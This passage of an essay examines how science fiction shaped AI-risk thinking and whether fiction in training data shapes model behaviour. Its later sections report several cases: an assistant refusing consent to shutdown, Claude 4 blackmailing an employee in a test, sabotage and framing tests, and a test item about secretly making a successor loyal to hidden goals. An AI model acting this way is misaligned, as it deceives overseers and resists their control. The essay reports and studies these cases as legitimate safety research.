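The second part is always zero, so the possibility that life is meaningless doesn't affect the result, however likely it is. The young Yudkowsky thought that the meaning of life was probably too hard for people to discover, so they needed a superintelligence to find it. If someone objected that the machine would wipe out humanity, he replied that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right.

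The cancellation is valid, but it doesn't show that *B* is larger than *N*. Yudkowsky reached that conclusion by assuming that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it, and that whatever such a mind felt bound to do would be what people mean by "right". Neither assumption came from Vinge. Yudkowsky blamed his own lack of rigour and said that neither science fiction nor his love of technology was the ultimate flaw. The essay's title comes from *Second Stage Lensmen*, a space adventure by E. E. Smith.

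People aren't the best judges of what influenced them as teenagers, however, and one of Yudkowsky's memories weakens his defence of science fiction. In *Raised in Technophilia*, another essay on Read the Sequences, he describes reading Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer who defended technology against its critics. Pournelle often warned that one carelessly sealed pressure suit can kill you in space. The warning made little impression on Yudkowsky, because in novels such accidents happened to minor characters, and the hero usually didn't die halfway through. If he remembers this correctly, the conventions of fiction helped make him too hopeful.

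### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky's fear of extinction began with an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Some of his fellow enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against, perhaps with impregnable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond won't stop a nuclear weapon, and that people couldn't even secure their computer networks. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might be at risk. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology did.

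On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the early mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which suggests the founders were already concerned about safety, but this wording comes from a tax form that the institute would have filed some time after it opened. Yudkowsky may also have wanted a friendly machine from the start without expecting that to be difficult.

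The change was gradual. In June 2001 the institute published the first full version of "Creating Friendly AI", on how to design a machine that would keep humane aims while it rewrote itself. MIRI dates Yudkowsky's realisation that alignment would be a real problem to between 2000 and 2003, and LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final step in 2003. In 1998 he had feared that ethical minds might have good reason to use up humanity, but now he saw that a very intelligent mind might not care about ethics at all.

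In 2002 Yudkowsky also ran a role-playing test of confinement. He played an AI locked in a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. He persuaded two gatekeepers to release him, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. The games resemble Vinge's puzzle about the prisoner, but Yudkowsky had no advantage in speed. Two games with volunteers and nothing at stake are weak evidence about real guards, though they do count against certainty that a person could never be persuaded to release an AI.

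The dates make it unlikely that science fiction alone made Yudkowsky fear AI. He read Vinge's sentence in 1996 but didn't fully turn to safety for another four to seven years. By September 1998 he also knew *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which contains the most vivid hostile superintelligence in Vinge's work, well enough to discuss its Powers. Two years later he still helped found an institute to bring superintelligence on sooner. Vinge gave him a goal, and he learned to fear it mostly by finding mistakes in his own reasoning. The institute, now called MIRI, wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment, which is nearly the opposite of its founders' original aim.

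### The charge that AI risk is science fiction

Several critics think the field inherited its hopes and fears. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that these hopes and fears belong to a bundle of related ideologies, including that of the Extropians, and traced the bundle back to eugenics. Charles Stross has written that technology billionaires absorbed the politics of old science fiction as well as its interest in rockets. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the grand futures the industry imagines owe much more to science fiction than to science.

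Vinge's admirers sometimes make a similar claim as praise. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* says that Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 contain basically every concept that people in AI argue about today. But both essays are nonfiction, and later writers didn't necessarily get an idea from Vinge just because he discussed it. In 1959, Good had already described an intelligence explosion that might exterminate humanity.

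People who reject the charge can point out that the technical papers start from I. J. Good's work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky begins with Good's thesis and asks how much more intelligent a machine becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft review, lists forerunners from Turing in 1950 onwards, including Vinge's 1993 essay but no novels.

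Such lists are weak evidence, because scholars cite what will persuade their readers and leave out what first excited them. They may also leave out novels because people often dismiss AI risk as "straight out of science fiction". One reader of an online history gave this reason when asking for Vinge to be described as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist.

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts by psychoanalysing people. Whether an AI's self-improvement accelerates depends on *k*, the ratio of the size of each improvement to the size of the one before. If *k* stays below 1, the gains shrink and progress levels off. If *k* stays at 1.1 and the first improvement is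 worth 10 points, the fiftieth alone is worth more than 1,000. The value of *k* depends on how intelligence works, not on whether the people worried about it grew up reading Vinge.

He also offered some evidence that progress needn't stop at the human level. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best people, and human brains aren't vastly larger than those of chimpanzees. But *k* can't be estimated from these examples, because programmers and faster hardware improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brains. He was arguing from computer science and biology, and critics need to answer him on those grounds.

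The origins of a belief matter, however, when people can't check the argument for it and rely on how many experts hold it. The agreement of a hundred researchers would count for a lot if they became worried independently, but for not much more than one person's opinion if they all became worried because they loved the same few books as teenagers. Most voters and legislators have no way to estimate *k*, so they have to judge partly by who is worried. The critics' history can't refute Good's or Wiener's arguments, but it is a sensible reason to ask how independent the worried experts are.

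### Who reached the conclusion without the books

A clean test of fiction's influence would need someone who had never read such stories and still concluded that superhuman machines might destroy humanity. None of the early scientists qualifies, since Turing and Wiener knew Butler's work and Good read science fiction. Almost anyone who can read has come across some version of the sorcerer's apprentice story.

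It is easier to show that people reached the conclusion without Vinge, since Good reached it in 1959. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem also wrote about machine intelligence in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). According to nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, the book went almost unnoticed and didn't appear in full in English until 2014, so Lem can have had little influence on English-speaking writers on the subject. His example shows that people came to the subject independently, but because he wrote science fiction himself, it doesn't show that they came to it without fiction.

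A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, was struck by how closely Wiener had anticipated the forum's discussions of AI risk, in a post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. People who had learned the ideas from Wiener would hardly have been surprised, so the forum seems to have rediscovered them. But the ideas may also have spread through so many people that their origin was forgotten.

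Scholars who study old manuscripts use shared errors as evidence of copying. Two scribes may both write the correct word independently, but if they make the same strange mistake, one has probably copied the other or both have copied the same source. Similarly, errors that make sense only in a plot would suggest that thinking about AI risk borrowed from fiction. The young Yudkowsky's confidence that he would survive, as heroes usually do, is a good candidate. He began to give it up in 1998. The assumption that a machine will take its orders as literally as a genie may be another. The idea that machines could design better machines isn't evidence of borrowing, because it follows from Good's definition and people could reach it without fiction.

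Swanwick seems to have had less influence than Vinge on early thinking about AI risk. Vinge cited *Vacuum Flowers* in his 1993 essay, so careful readers of that essay have at least seen the title. But Swanwick's name doesn't appear in Minsky's afterword, in Yudkowsky's accounts of how he came to the subject, or in MIRI's history of itself. His picture of the Comprise is as disturbing as anything in Vinge, and his next novel won a major prize. The difference may be that Vinge was a computer scientist who also stated his ideas as arguments, with dates, while Swanwick expressed his only in novels. Two writers are too few to prove this, but what Yudkowsky took from page 47 was also an argument.

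## Whether a story can count as evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky found his life's work in a book of science fiction, but he wrote the best-known argument against using science fiction as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people usually respond by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People object that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were citing a real war, though hardly anyone thinks the films are true.

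### The case against arguing from fiction

A novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can divide belief among many. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a parody whose hero creeps through a spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. Characters can be ignorant, but their author has to decide which weapon the hero carries. Reading a hundred novels about AI therefore teaches someone nothing about how likely any of the outcomes in them is.

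Authors also choose outcomes that make good plots. Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning or a successor. He thought this might be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes repel, but less entertaining to watch. He called the resulting distortion good-story bias. People who judge the danger by the stories they remember will expect a disaster that humans can fight.

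Knowing about this bias doesn't fix the problem, because every detail an author adds makes the whole story less likely to be true. Suppose that a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

A story is more likely to come true if its details support one another, but it can never be more likely than its least likely detail. Readers tend to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though its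 scenario was only one of the ways relations could break off.

Yudkowsky thinks science fiction does the most damage when people choose which possibility to discuss, before they argue about probabilities. He measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of a claim. If a claim is so specific that its odds start at 1 to 2^100, 98 bits of evidence bring them to 1 to 4, and seven more bring them to 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim worth considering. A person who starts by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, hasn't gathered that evidence. Even if the answer is "no", the discussion is still about whether people or machines would win a war. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if there were no other possibilities.

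People can also treat characters they remember from fiction as data. The Borg in *Star Trek* are cold, aggressive people with machines in their brains, so viewers who hear about brain implants expect the implants to make people cold, even though the Borg are invented. A reader who opposes such implants because of Swanwick's Comprise makes the same mistake, unless the reader can also explain how a real implant would lead to something like the Comprise.

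Yudkowsky admits in the essay that he once did this. Someone had argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to add much intelligence, pointing out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. He then realised that Tunç couldn't be crippled, because he wasn't real. We can say only that Vinge chose to write him that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to what he expected to happen.

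That last point leaves stories a small role as evidence, because an author's choice may reveal what a knowledgeable person believes. The choice should change a reader's odds by the ratio

P(author writes it | it is true) / P(author writes it | it is false)

If Vinge was twice as likely to depict something when it was true as when it was false, a reader who gave it a 10% chance should move to about 18%. But if the plot required it either way, the reader should stay at 10%. Tunç's weakness is close to the second case, since Vinge regularly handicapped his superhuman characters because he couldn't write them otherwise.

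### What a story can still do

Besides making forecasts about AI, people argue about whether a certain rule would keep a machine safe, and a single counterexample can refute such a rule even if it is improbable. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", humanoids follow an order to guard people from harm and leave them with nothing to do, which is a counterexample to the idea that a machine following that order can't hurt people. Readers can check that the humanoids' behaviour follows from their directive, because the story states it, but they can't check whether anyone could build a humanoid. Stories about time travel can be consistent too, so a story can show that an outcome is consistent with certain assumptions but not that it is physically possible.

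Stories can also make a mechanism definite enough to criticise, unlike a general warning that AI might get out. Vinge's prisoner, for example, thinks a million times faster than its jailers. Because Vinge gave a number, a critic can work out how long the prisoner waits between messages and object that the jailers could stop its clock.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends fiction on similar grounds. It grants that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction lets the public reason about such scenarios. People can then dismiss unfounded fears, and may consider fears they would otherwise have rejected as far-fetched. This is right as long as somebody does the reasoning. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, gives a discouraging example. A 100-page US Navy report referred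 to Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which she found "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. Asimov got many of his plots from the ways the laws fail.

### What the High Lab can teach

The laboratory disaster in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which researchers build a hostile mind by following recipes from an ancient archive, is a useful test of both views. A careful reader can learn several things from it:

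- Guarding an archive doesn't help if the guards build what it describes.
- The thought that a library can't act assumes that nobody will act on what they read there.
- People studying a possibly dangerous system shouldn't take their safety procedures from it.
- A test for whether a mind is present can come back negative while the plan that will produce one is already under way.

Each of these arguments is still good when stated about an unnamed laboratory instead of the novel's. That is a fair test of what a story has contributed, and the rest of the High Lab story fails it. We can't learn from the novel how many archives are traps, because Vinge wrote about only one. Nor can we learn whether a real superintelligence would be hostile or how quickly it would act, because he decided both. The novel is also no guide to people's motives, since Vinge changed the researchers' motive between drafts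 to fix a weak plot.

The freighter's escape is the least informative event. The freighter carries the one thing that can stop the Blight, and if the Blight had caught it, the book would have ended after the prologue. Vinge needed survivors to write a full-length novel, whether or not he thought that people would get a second chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the escape gives readers little reason to feel reassured.

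### *AI 2027*

Vinge never claimed that his novels were forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) do present *AI 2027* as a forecast, although it tells a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI agents speed up the company's research, leading to an intelligence explosion, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful, but in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander warns that even successful alignment would by default leave power with a few dozen technology magnates and US officials, which he calls "technofeudalism".

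Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they wrote the scenario because they thought there were no good ones that tried to play events all the way through. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the roles of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

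Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and isn't a recommendation. But they had Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrite it in an engaging style, and he hopes it will change what people do. In a post collected on the page *ai 2027*, he imagines researchers debating whether to let AI systems reason in a form that people can't read, and hopes one of them will remember that allowing this doomed humanity in the story. This is a reasonable use of fiction if it leads the researchers to look up the arguments about unreadable reasoning. If they reject the design simply because it went badly in *AI 2027*, they are treating the story as evidence, like someone who cites *The Terminator*.

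A story has to give each event one date, so it leaves out the probabilities of other dates, which a table could show. The title of *AI 2027* is an example. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI with human-level abilities in every area, but their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 22% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2028, yet there is a 78% chance that it won't happen in 2027. By publication, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028. Scott Alexander writes that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

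The authors then changed their forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model*, published by the nonprofit they work for, the AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. Newspapers reported that they had postponed the end of the world, and the authors complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several of these articles contained substantial errors. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

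The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the one in their story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

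Others read the evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of that milestone for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, who also writes science fiction, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario predicted, and that the gap is widening. Both sides are arguing about measurements. None of the revisions, in either direction, drew on the story, and its text still gives the same dates.

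The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (2025), Marcus argues that events might conceivably go exactly as described but are vastly more likely to go some other way. The same is true of every detailed forecast, including very good ones. If a forecast contains ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, there is an 89% chance that at least one is wrong, but on average eight are right. Marcus also declared, prematurely, that human-level AI wasn't coming in 2027.

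A better way to judge a detailed forecast is to grade each detail separately. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on one programming test by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they expected. They were grading their own forecast, but they published the predictions and results for others to check. The details made the story as a whole unlikely, but they also made it possible to grade. Nobody can yet grade the story's endings, which are probably what most readers remember.

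### The author of the fallacy writes stories

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put an invented story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company trains an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself, obtains money and human helpers, and eventually causes a pandemic. People need AI to fight the disease, so they give it more and more computing power, and in the end everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't predicting these events and claim to know only the ending, just as a club player facing a grandmaster can foresee the result without foreseeing the moves.

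An unlikely story can belong to a likely group. If 1,000 different stories end in extinction, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and no two can both happen, the chance of extinction is 50%. A hole in the plot of Sable rules out only one of them, so critics who stop there have missed the argument. But anyone can also write 1,000 stories in which people survive. Judging which group is more probable requires reasons that apply to the whole group, such as why an AI would want things its makers didn't intend. The book argues for those reasons in other chapters. The Sable chapter can make one route to extinction easier to imagine, but if it leaves readers more convinced than those arguments did, they have been swayed by the storytelling.

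Yudkowsky's parable about Klurl and Trapaucius, published the same year, drew the complaint that he had committed a fallacy he himself had described. The two characters, whose names play on the robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, are machines who debate whether the flesh creatures on a distant planet could be dangerous to them. Trapaucius is confident and argues badly, while Klurl keeps offering examples of what might go wrong. The planet turns out to be Earth and closely matches Klurl's examples. A reader objected that this makes Klurl's arguments look far more precise than they are, and that the problem is worse because Yudkowsky had introduced the piece as essentially nonfiction in dialogue form.

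A defender replied that Klurl repeatedly denies being able to predict exactly what they will find, so the coincidence isn't meant to support the lesson. The defender also proposed a way to tell fair stories from unfair ones. A story where someone prays to win the lottery and then wins is unfair, because most people who pray for that don't win. A story where someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because that is roughly what happens to people who take classes.

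This is a sensible test, but accepting it concedes most of the critics' argument. To apply it, a reader must already know how often people who pray win lotteries, or how often people who take carpentry classes build tables. Readers can learn this from real lotteries and carpenters, but there are no past superintelligences to count, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about which stories are fair. The parable can't settle that disagreement. Its defender said much the same thing, that the two sides disagreed about reality and not about how to use stories.

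### What stories do to readers

Stories can influence people whether or not they are good evidence. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: living much longer | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
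| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the AI turns against people |

Control links each hope to its fear. For example, Forster's people in their cells have every wish met and no longer want one another's company. The survey is now mainly useful as a history of what people imagined before chatbots became common. It fits Bostrom's complaint rather well, because none of its eight headings quite describes a machine that destroys humanity without caring about it either way. Cave and Dihal argue that what people imagine about AI can affect how they develop, use and regulate it, but sorting stories doesn't measure that effect.

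Fiction's influence on computing is difficult to measure. Jordan (2018), in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, found that most accounts of it were scattered anecdotes, and gathered 1,400 papers containing the phrase "science fiction" to look for better evidence. He cites the record of a 1999 conference on human-computer interaction, which invited Vinge and Swanwick to its opening session to predict the interfaces of the future. Researchers were evidently willing to listen to them, but that doesn't show that anyone designed something differently as a result.

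Experiments can test whether a story influences people who are exposed to it. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that the more absorbed people were in a story about a murder at a shopping mall, the more closely their beliefs matched it afterwards. Telling them that the story was fiction made little difference. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that knowing a film is invented doesn't protect viewers from its influence. However, people who already held those beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

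In an experiment published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each person that a chatbot was caring, manipulative, or without motives, then had them talk to it. Everyone used the same chatbot, but people who believed it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy and effective. A few words about an AI's character can therefore change how people experience it, but neither experiment tested whether a novel about AI changes what its readers think of AI, or how long such a change would last.

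### What stories do to governments

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that accounts of AI's future narrow the choices that governments consider. They compared three manifestos. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments build an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance unless regulators get in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist it. The three manifestos call for nearly opposite things, but according to Oldenburg and Papyshev each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

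Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in law. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the computing power used to train a model, which assumes that more computing means more danger. The criticism has some force, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. But a bad threshold doesn't show that a story produced it, since regulators may have wanted something they could count. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they haven't traced how such ideas reach policymakers, and they studied only one text from each camp, none of them fiction.

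They would rather have governments watch what AI systems do and keep adjusting the rules, treating frightening scenarios as hypotheses to test. One objection is that nobody can adjust the rules after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and point to nuclear regulators, who learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They leave open whether the comparison holds. It would fail in the case Vinge described, where the first serious accident leaves no chance to learn from it.

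*AI 2027* is a more direct case, because Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Marcus thinks it pushed national policy in the wrong direction. The story warns against a race to build superintelligence, but he argues that it also helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic by making superhuman AI seem imminent, which attracts investors and makes racing look sensible. He doesn't prove that the story had this effect, and the companies were already saying much the same. Still, a reader can easily accept a story's premise and reject its moral. Someone persuaded that superintelligence will arrive in two years may conclude that their own country should build it first. The AI Futures Project's next work, published in July 2026, openly proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

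## Whether stories about AI change how AI systems behave

Stories about AI influence some of their readers, and they are also part of the text that companies train AI systems on. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. To predict how a passage about a detective will continue, the model has to learn what detectives usually do. It learns what an "AI" usually does in the same way, and much of the writing about AI features machines that lie, resist shutdown or kill their crew. In the next stage, post-training, the company trains the model to answer as a helpful assistant, and usually describes that assistant to the model as an AI.

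If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, a model behaves partly as its training text led it to predict an AI would behave. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) brought the idea to wide attention among AI safety researchers. TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real but has called it "pretty hypothetical".

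Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of how text about AI could change a model's behavior. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and told it in training that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, treating the description of the chatbot as an instruction.

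Turner has noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in AI systems looks suspiciously like the misbehaviour people had already predicted online. The resemblance has at least three possible explanations. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. Anthropic suspected the third in one case. While training Claude 4, it found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because transcripts from that research, which were not fiction, had got into the training text.

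### The novel behind a refusal

Researchers first found signs of a link between science fiction and AI behavior in 2023. An early Anthropic assistant had refused to consent to a shutdown, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which passages of training text had done most to make such an answer likely. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the top passage came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. In the passage, the crew is about to leave the computer HAL behind, and HAL is sorry that they can't stay and asks why.

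The second passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and didn't mention AI. The top-ranked passages for a much smaller model merely shared words with the answer, and one of them was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. So the larger model seems to have drawn on a theme, the wish to go on living, from passages about human characters as well as machines.

Grosse and colleagues also looked at answers in which the assistant played a superintelligence that gathers resources or makes paperclips whatever the consequences. The passages that most influenced these answers were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. If such text is harmful, careful warnings do as much harm as thrillers.

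The method is rough because it estimates the effect of small changes to a finished model and ignores post-training, and the team could search only part of the training text. Influence was also spread over many passages, so the results don't show that the model would have agreed to the shutdown if Clarke had never written *2010*.

### Four models trained on different text

A better test is to train several models from scratch and change only what the text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used four mixes of text:

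- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to say about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without most of its discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data.
- **Bad AI added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% of new text in which AIs choose harmful actions.
- **Good AI added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% of new text in which AIs face similar choices and act well.

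Other AI models wrote the added text, which came to nearly 15 million documents. Some were science-fiction passages and film plots, but others took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The experiment therefore tests the effect of writing about AI in general and can't show how much of that effect comes from stories.

The team then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them harmful. In one question based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The new documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents, so they test whether what the models learned carries over to new situations. The table gives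 the share of harmful choices. Its last column is for the 2,671 questions, asked with no prompt telling the model what sort of assistant it is.

| Training text | Before post-training | Before post-training, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

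Removing talk of AI helped, and adding good examples helped far more, even on the held-out questions. The bad examples had less effect, raising the rate by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others.

A model that guessed would score 50% on this test, because the team averaged results over both orders of the answers. The unfiltered model scored 45%, which is close to chance. It may have learned little about what an AI ought to do, rather than learning a firm association between AIs and harm.

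Surprisingly, after all four models went through the same post-training, the model with the bad examples did better than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to remove. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic language.

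That result depends on when the bad examples appear in training. In another version, the team added them only in the last 1%. This model made the harmful choice about 74% of the time before post-training, well above chance, and 46% afterwards, 11 points higher than the unfiltered model. So bad text can do lasting harm if it comes late, though the same kind of text seems to have done some good when spread through all of training. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

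Post-training also made the best model slightly worse, raising its rate from 9% to 13%. The team attributes this to the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% with good examples and 34% without.

In the trial most relevant to novelists, described in an appendix, the team replaced the targeted documents with fiction, including out-of-copyright books rewritten so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. This worked much less well. Most of the text in fiction is about plot, scenery and other characters, and a small model may not generalize from a story about a river journey to a question about deceiving evaluators. If fiction about kind AI has so little effect on these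 models, fiction about cruel AI may not have much either, but the team didn't test that by itself.

There are other reasons for caution. Each full training run cost about $35,000, so the team trained each version only once and can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and choosing between two written answers isn't the same as acting. Good examples also aren't the only way to get a low score. OLMo 3, a model of similar size whose makers used no such intervention, scored 15% on the same questions after its own, more extensive training.

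### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The best-known claim about science fiction's effect on AI systems concerns a test that Anthropic published in 2025. A model handled email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Claude 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and so did models from other companies.

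*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) considers three explanations for such behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, another part of post-training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers now think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no practice at using tools such as email. They argue that the model therefore treated the unfamiliar test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it expected an AI character to behave. They say those expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

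In a related test, where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. One would expect this if post-training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude without changing the model's idea of other AIs. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

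The researchers then tried to change how the model predicts AIs will behave by training it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation in a psychologically healthy way, for instance by setting boundaries or not being too hard on itself. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

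Training the model on less literary text worked better. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the model's average rate of misbehavior across three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) to about 1%. Training it on examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very like the tests had only cut the rate from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. The model seems to have learned more from explanations of why an action is wrong than from examples of good behavior alone.

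### Other causes that fit the same results

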